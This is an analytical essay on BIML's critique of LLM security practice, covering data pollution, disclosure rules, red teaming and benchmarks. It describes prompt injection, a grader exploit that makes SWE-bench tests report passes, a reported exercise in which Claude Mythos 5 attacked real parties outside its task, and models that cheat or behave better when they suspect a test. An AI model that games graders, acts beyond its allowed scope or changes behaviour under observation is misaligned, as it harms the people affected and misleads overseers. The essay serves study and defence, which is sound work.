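Deliberate use of synthetic data is easier to control than recursive pollution, because developers know which text is synthetic and can check it. They can test a program or verify a proof before training on it, but they have no comparable check for most of what they collect from the web. Even so, LLMs have improved greatly since 2024 while the amount of machine-written text online has grown. Recursive pollution remains a good reason to track where data come from, but ranking it above every other risk is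 harder to justify.

McGraw, Geer and Figueroa wrote that only web collections made by 2021 are free of LLM output. Venugopal and colleagues found in 2011 that machine translations were already common on the web for some languages.

### Data feudalism

Pollution makes older, cleaner data more valuable, so the companies that hold such data have less reason to share them. McGraw and colleagues call the result "data feudalism", in which the serfs are the ordinary users who wrote much of the material. They also compare the early internet to a wilderness that the first settlers are now dividing up with barbed wire. Large platforms increasingly keep competitors away from the search records, social media posts and computer code they hold. Publishers such as the *New York Times* want payment for work that vendors have already used.

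McGraw and colleagues say that large machine learning companies shared data freely until ChatGPT became popular. They also cite a projection by Pablo Villalobos and others that models could use up the supply of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Data feudalism is part of why the black box matters so much to BIML, because newcomers that cannot obtain enough data have to build on the established companies' models and accept the hidden risks.

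The comparison has limits, because two companies can train on the same article, while land can have only one crop at a time. The scarcity comes from contracts, technical barriers and copyright, all of which governments can change. McGraw and colleagues also see some hope in smaller models trained on carefully chosen data, and in OLMo, a project that has released its data and tools along with its models. McGraw conceded to Farrow that fencing off older data might help keep recent pollution out.

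Disclosure could lead more data owners to restrict access to their data. Once a vendor publishes its sources, the owners of those sources know whom to charge or block. Large companies can afford licences more easily than new ones can, so a rule meant to make large language models more transparent might leave fewer companies able to build them.

### Regulating models before their uses

BIML wants governments to regulate foundation models first and their uses second, according to its press release in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024). Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) notes that the report calls it "folly" to control how people use LLMs without controlling how companies design and build them. One foundation model may support thousands of applications. If its training data is faulty,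 each application builder has to deal with the same fault separately, without the information needed to find it.

This is a good argument for regulating models, but a weaker one for delaying regulation of how they are used. A wrong answer matters much more in a prescription than in a poem, and the company that trained the model may not know which one its customers are using it to write. Regulators can also act on dangerous uses without waiting for a full account of the training data.

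Developers had voluntarily disclosed little. In 2024, commercial developers gave US federal auditors only high-level information about their training data, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a July 2025 government meeting on software supply chains had the same difficulty and did not know how to work around the secrecy.

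Vendors can object that their choice of data is a trade secret, since a rival could copy a good mixture without paying for the experiments behind it. They can also object to the cost of documenting such large collections. Cost is the weaker objection for new models, because recording sources during collection is much easier than reconstructing the history of an old collection.

There is also a security objection to disclosure, and BIML's own 2020 list supports it. In one entry, BIML warns that attackers who know how a system filters its data may be able to craft material that gets through. A published list of sources would likewise show them where to plant it. But in another entry, BIML argues that opaque systems are easier to attack because it is harder to notice when something has gone wrong. Vendors could address both concerns by publishing a general list of sources and showing the sensitive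 details only to auditors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) concludes that auditors can examine a model much more thoroughly if they can see its internal workings or information about its development, and discusses safeguards for this access.

A more basic problem with the food label comparison is that nobody can yet say reliably what a given website does to a model, whereas people already know what peanuts do to someone with an allergy. McGraw accepted that a list of sources would not explain how a model works, but he thought it would be better than none. Disclosure would probably help more with questions that have a clear answer, such as whether a vendor used private medical records, than with predicting how a model will behave.

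The European Union has adopted part of what BIML wants. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In a template issued in July 2025, the European Commission asks them to name large public datasets, list the web domains that supplied the most text and describe any synthetic data they made for training. Providers must also tell application builders what type of data they used, where it came from and how they selected it, although many open models are exempt from this second requirement. These rules took effect in August 2025, before most of the Act's rules on high-risk uses, which is the order BIML recommended.

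The summary falls short of McGraw's demand for a list of "exactly what" vendors took from the internet. A domain name does not identify the pages a vendor used, and providers only have to describe licensed private data in general terms. The section on synthetic data does not cover machine-written text that providers accidentally collected from the web, so the summary does little to address recursive pollution.

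Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the disclosure rules. An evaluation could reveal more of the black box than the public summary does, but the Commission does not have to share everything it learns with the companies building on the model.

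## Red teaming, benchmarks or design review

Anyone who evaluates a model, such as a regulator or a hospital thinking of buying one, has to decide what counts as evidence that it is secure. AI companies rely heavily on tests such as red teaming, in which people attack a model to find harmful or insecure behaviour, and benchmarks, which score many models on the same tasks. McGraw thinks such tests can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure.

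### What a failed attack proves

"You cannot pen test your way to security," McGraw said in his 2024 interview with Farrow. A penetration test, or pen test, is an attack that a company commissions on its own system. The test can reveal flaws, but a failed attack shows only that those attackers did not get in with the methods they used.

McGraw and Farrow discussed two government efforts that McGraw thought ignored this. In 2023 the White House backed an event at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where visitors tried to make LLMs misbehave. McGraw said the plan made him mad and that the officials behind it probably didn't know how the technology worked. He also criticised NIST for "piling up the attacks". He said NIST believes that testers can declare a new system secure if none of the known attacks works on it.

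This is a poor description of NIST's position. NIST (2025) presents its catalogue of attacks as a common language for later standards and guides. Apostol Vassilev, who supervises AI security research there, has also said that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* that Vassilev wants companies to keep attacking their own systems, patch what they find and prepare to recover from the attacks that get through. He hopes to make new exploits difficult and costly to find, a more modest aim than proving that a system is secure. McGraw's objection applies better to a company that uses NIST's catalogue as a checklist. The objection is also a little unfair to the DEF CON event, since people can look for flaws without promising that they have found them all.

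McGraw is right that a test reveals little about attacks unlike the ones tried, but a failed attack can still be informative. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts of one kind and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the success rate is probably below 1%. This result could help a company choose between two models, but it is less reassuring if attackers can automate their attempts. Even if one attempt in 1,000 works, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

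McGraw calls a test of this kind a "badness-ometer". He said on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in March 2026 that it can show how bad things are, but that a reading of zero means "pretty much nothing". He thinks many current evaluations and red-teaming reports are just fancier badness-ometers. His guest Gadi Evron, who runs an AI security company, replied that a badness-ometer might be useful anyway, because companies are adopting AI too quickly to wait for a better one.

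### No security meter

In May 2026 BIML extended the argument to benchmarks with *No Security Meter for AI*, which describes current security benchmarks as "Halloween costumes in a security theater". BIML complains that publishing a benchmark often contaminates it, since later models may train on the questions, and that benchmarks tend to measure narrow performance instead of general ability. Security is especially hard to score because it is a property of a whole system, so the same model may be fairly harmless in an app that suggests recipes and dangerous in one that can move money.

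McGraw also told Goldman that benchmarks tend to measure how well AI performs security tasks, such as finding flaws in software. A model can be very good at this and still be easy to trick. Public benchmarks may no longer be informative even as tests of hacking skill. Slater, whose company sells continuous red teaming, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that its AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He wants longer tests in realistic systems that also record how much an attack costs.

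Independent research supports BIML's complaint that benchmarks are narrow. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and finds that 81% test only for risks that their makers defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of hostile prompts. That finding is a reason to build broader benchmarks, but it doesn't show that a narrow one is useless for the risk it covers.

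BIML compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when people concentrated on buffer overflows and penetration testing. Now they concentrate on red teaming and prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a model will read. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for an AI assistant to forward its user's email. The comparison is good because buffer overflows and prompt injection both exploit confusion between data and instructions. A buffer overflow can make a computer run an attacker's data as code, and an LLM receives its instructions and data in the same stream of text.

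The remedies are less alike, because programmers can prevent many overflows by checking the length of the data, but if Vassilev is right about guardrails, prompts have no such simple check. In a design review, reviewers can still ask what an assistant could do once someone has fooled it. If the part that reads strangers' messages cannot send email or spend money, a successful injection does much less damage. Red teamers could try thousands of phrasings without anyone considering that restriction. But it makes the assistant less useful, and customers may not accept the drawbacks of a safer design. Tim Schulz, who runs the AI security company Starseer, told McGraw on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that even a perfect defence against prompt injection would be "dead on arrival" if it added 60 seconds to each request.

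BIML itself recommends cleaning up "our WHAT piles", apparently its jargon for training data, and using good assurance processes. In his lecture slides, McGraw uses HOW for the method that an ordinary program spells out, so WHAT presumably means the examples that a learning system gets instead. If so, BIML is repeating its earlier advice to find out where data come from and remove what is false or harmful.

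### High scores without doing the tasks

BIML supports its criticism of benchmarks with a study from the University of California, Berkeley. BIML says the researchers showed that an agent could get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) without completing any tasks. This slightly overstates the result. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the researchers' program scored 100% on six benchmarks and about 98% on a seventh, GAIA, but only 73% on the eighth, OSWorld.

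*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026), a Berkeley paper, covers ten benchmarks and explains how such scores are possible. It begins with SWE-bench, which gives an agent real reports of software bugs and asks it to fix them. The grader installs the agent's fix in a separate environment, runs the project's tests there and accepts the results. Before running the tests, it restores the original test files in case the agent has changed them, but it leaves new files alone. An agent can therefore add a nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every reported result to a pass.

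The researchers then built BenchJack, an automated red-teaming program that uses a coding agent. It examines how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, and looks for eight kinds of flaw the researchers had identified from earlier cases of cheating. It then writes an exploit and checks how far the exploit raises the score. To keep the test realistic, the researchers required each exploit to go through the benchmark's official starting procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during the evaluation.

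BenchJack found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task. The exception, AgentBench, contains several kinds of task, and the exploit did not work on all of them. Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to cheat; on SWE-bench, one flaw was enough.

The researchers also had another coding agent patch the benchmarks, then ran BenchJack again. The patches almost always stopped the original exploit, but on most benchmarks BenchJack found another one. Only four patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On those four benchmarks, up to three rounds of patching and attack brought the share below 10%. The table gives four examples from the ten.

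| Benchmark | What the agent should do | Main flaw | Result of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix software bugs | The grader trusts results that the agent's code can change | Still wide open after one round |
| Terminal-Bench | Do jobs through a command line | The agent and the grader are not properly separated | Still wide open after one round |
| WebArena | Complete tasks on websites | The agent can reach the answers, and the grader matches text too loosely | No working exploit within three rounds |
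| OSWorld | Use desktop programs | The grader trusts output that the agent can influence | No working exploit within three rounds |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the persistent flaws are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". McGraw has made a similar argument about software since the 1990s, and here measurements support it. But a red-teaming program found the flaws, and repeated attack and patching worked well on benchmarks with sound designs. The results therefore support designing for security first and then attacking the design, but they don't justify giving up on attacks.

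The study also has less to do with security benchmarks than BIML's use of it suggests. Most of the ten benchmarks measure skill at tasks such as programming or using websites. Wang and colleagues showed that an agent could cheat on them, not that most published scores came from cheating, though some partly did. They cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying fixes from the project's history.

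### Behaviour that nobody designed

A design review starts from a description of how a system works. For an LLM, this description leaves out a great deal, because the model's behaviour comes from training and nobody fully understands the result. Developers often have to run a model to find out what it will do.

A hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why this matters. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that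 its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models.

A reviewer looking at a diagram of the model could hardly have predicted this behaviour, which testing revealed. But the reviewer might have questioned the test's internet access, which AISI had deliberately left on and no longer provides as standard. Without it, the attacks would probably have stayed inside the simulation.

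Supporters of benchmarks also value them for comparison. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that scores a system's safety under normal conditions and again during an attack, using the same criteria. Suppose one chatbot gives safe answers to 95% of ordinary requests but only 70% during an attack, while another goes from 90% to 85%. A buyer who expects hostile users would have a reason to prefer the second, even though the scores don't prove that either chatbot is secure.

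A benchmark can measure how often different models cheat, which a design review without scores cannot do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared several models on an unfinished benchmark that tempts them to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, while Opus 5.5, which had the next lowest rate, cheated in about 30%.

A model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of the closely related Mythos 5.2 for signs that such a suspicion had affected a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

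A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task that was not designed as a trap but had a flawed grader, and peralice concluded that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. peralice calls the work very tentative, but the results make it risky to treat the 10% as a forecast of behaviour outside tests.

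Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model may have recognised the test. McGraw's badness-ometer has the same asymmetry, but he was testing ordinary software, which cannot recognise a test.

Tests can also cause harm. Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026. The evaluator METR later investigated. Developers typically have one AI agent watch another and try to stop it before it does harm, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. This strengthens the case for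 strict limits on what agents can reach, which apply whether or not a monitor detects bad behaviour. Engineers also have to test those limits by attacking them, because a system designed to be isolated may not be isolated in practice.

Some testers told Axios that they now have days instead of weeks to study a model before release, which leaves little time for any of this. Looking inside models might eventually help. Schulz said that simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity can catch some kinds of abuse much more effectively than filters outside the model. Starseer, which McGraw advises, sells tools of this kind.

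### Measuring what companies do

BIML proposes measuring what organisations do to secure AI, as BSIMM does for software. An assessor might ask whether a company records the sources of its training data, reviews designs before building and limits what its agents can do. The results do not depend on whether a model recognises that it is being tested, although a company could inflate them by holding reviews that nobody takes seriously.

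BIML's summary of its paper contains no evidence that companies with fuller security programmes suffer fewer break-ins. The latest edition of BSIMM documents 128 activities at more than 100 firms, according to Black Duck, the company behind it. Comparing those activities with later break-ins would be hard, because large firms with good security teams may attract more attacks and also notice more of them. Still, BIML criticises benchmarks for failing to measure security, and it has not yet shown that its alternative measures security any better.

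There is no AI version of BSIMM yet either. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, McGraw asked Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud who helped with the original, whether there was enough stable data to build one. Venables said the field was probably "on the cusp". A survey of leading firms is most useful when those firms have already learned what works. In a field as young as AI security, it might only show which practices are popular.

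Venables' list of what companies should manage is compatible with both sides. It includes the software's whole life cycle, data, operational risk, access rights and testing. He thinks AI systems need continuous testing because their behaviour can drift, whereas companies usually test ordinary software when they change it. Red teaming would be one part of such a programme, and engineers could revise the design after a poor result.

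### BIML's influence

BIML has won attention from people who shape security practice. A week after BIML announced *No Security Meter for AI*, the security author Bruce Schneier reprinted its executive summary on his blog, introducing it with the words "Good report" (Schneier, 2026, *On AI Security*). Purdue University's security research centre also listed a seminar by McGraw on the paper for November 2026. This attention helped the paper reach readers, but it isn't evidence that a company changed how it builds AI.

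In April 2026 BIML met near Washington with NIST, the software-security community OWASP and several other standards groups to discuss AI security guidance. Goldman reports that they were trying to deal with overlapping frameworks and competing recommendations. McGraw met people there who write widely used guidance, but this does not show that they adopted BIML's ideas. Vassilev's call for continual red teaming suggests that at least one participant had a different emphasis.

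The clearest case of adoption is still Irius Risk's use of the 2020 list in its threat-modelling product, but McGraw chaired that company's technical advisory board. Adam Shostack's review of the list on the Shostack + Friends Blog is better evidence of independent interest, though he did not report using the list on a system.

Similar ideas are weaker evidence of influence. NIST's taxonomy, like BIML's, covers data poisoning, attacks on inputs and the extraction of private information, but both groups drew on the same research literature. Dark Reading presented the two groups' January 2024 publications as parallel efforts. Wang and colleagues likewise call for benchmarks that are "secure by design", but they say they derived their list of flaws from past incidents of cheating.

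When McGraw asked who was doing machine learning security, Venables named Google's Secure AI Framework, the Coalition for Secure AI that grew out of it, the Cloud Security Alliance and a standard for auditors called AIUC-1. He said these efforts had moved from abstract principles to specific controls. He then mentioned BIML as a possible home for an AI version of BSIMM.
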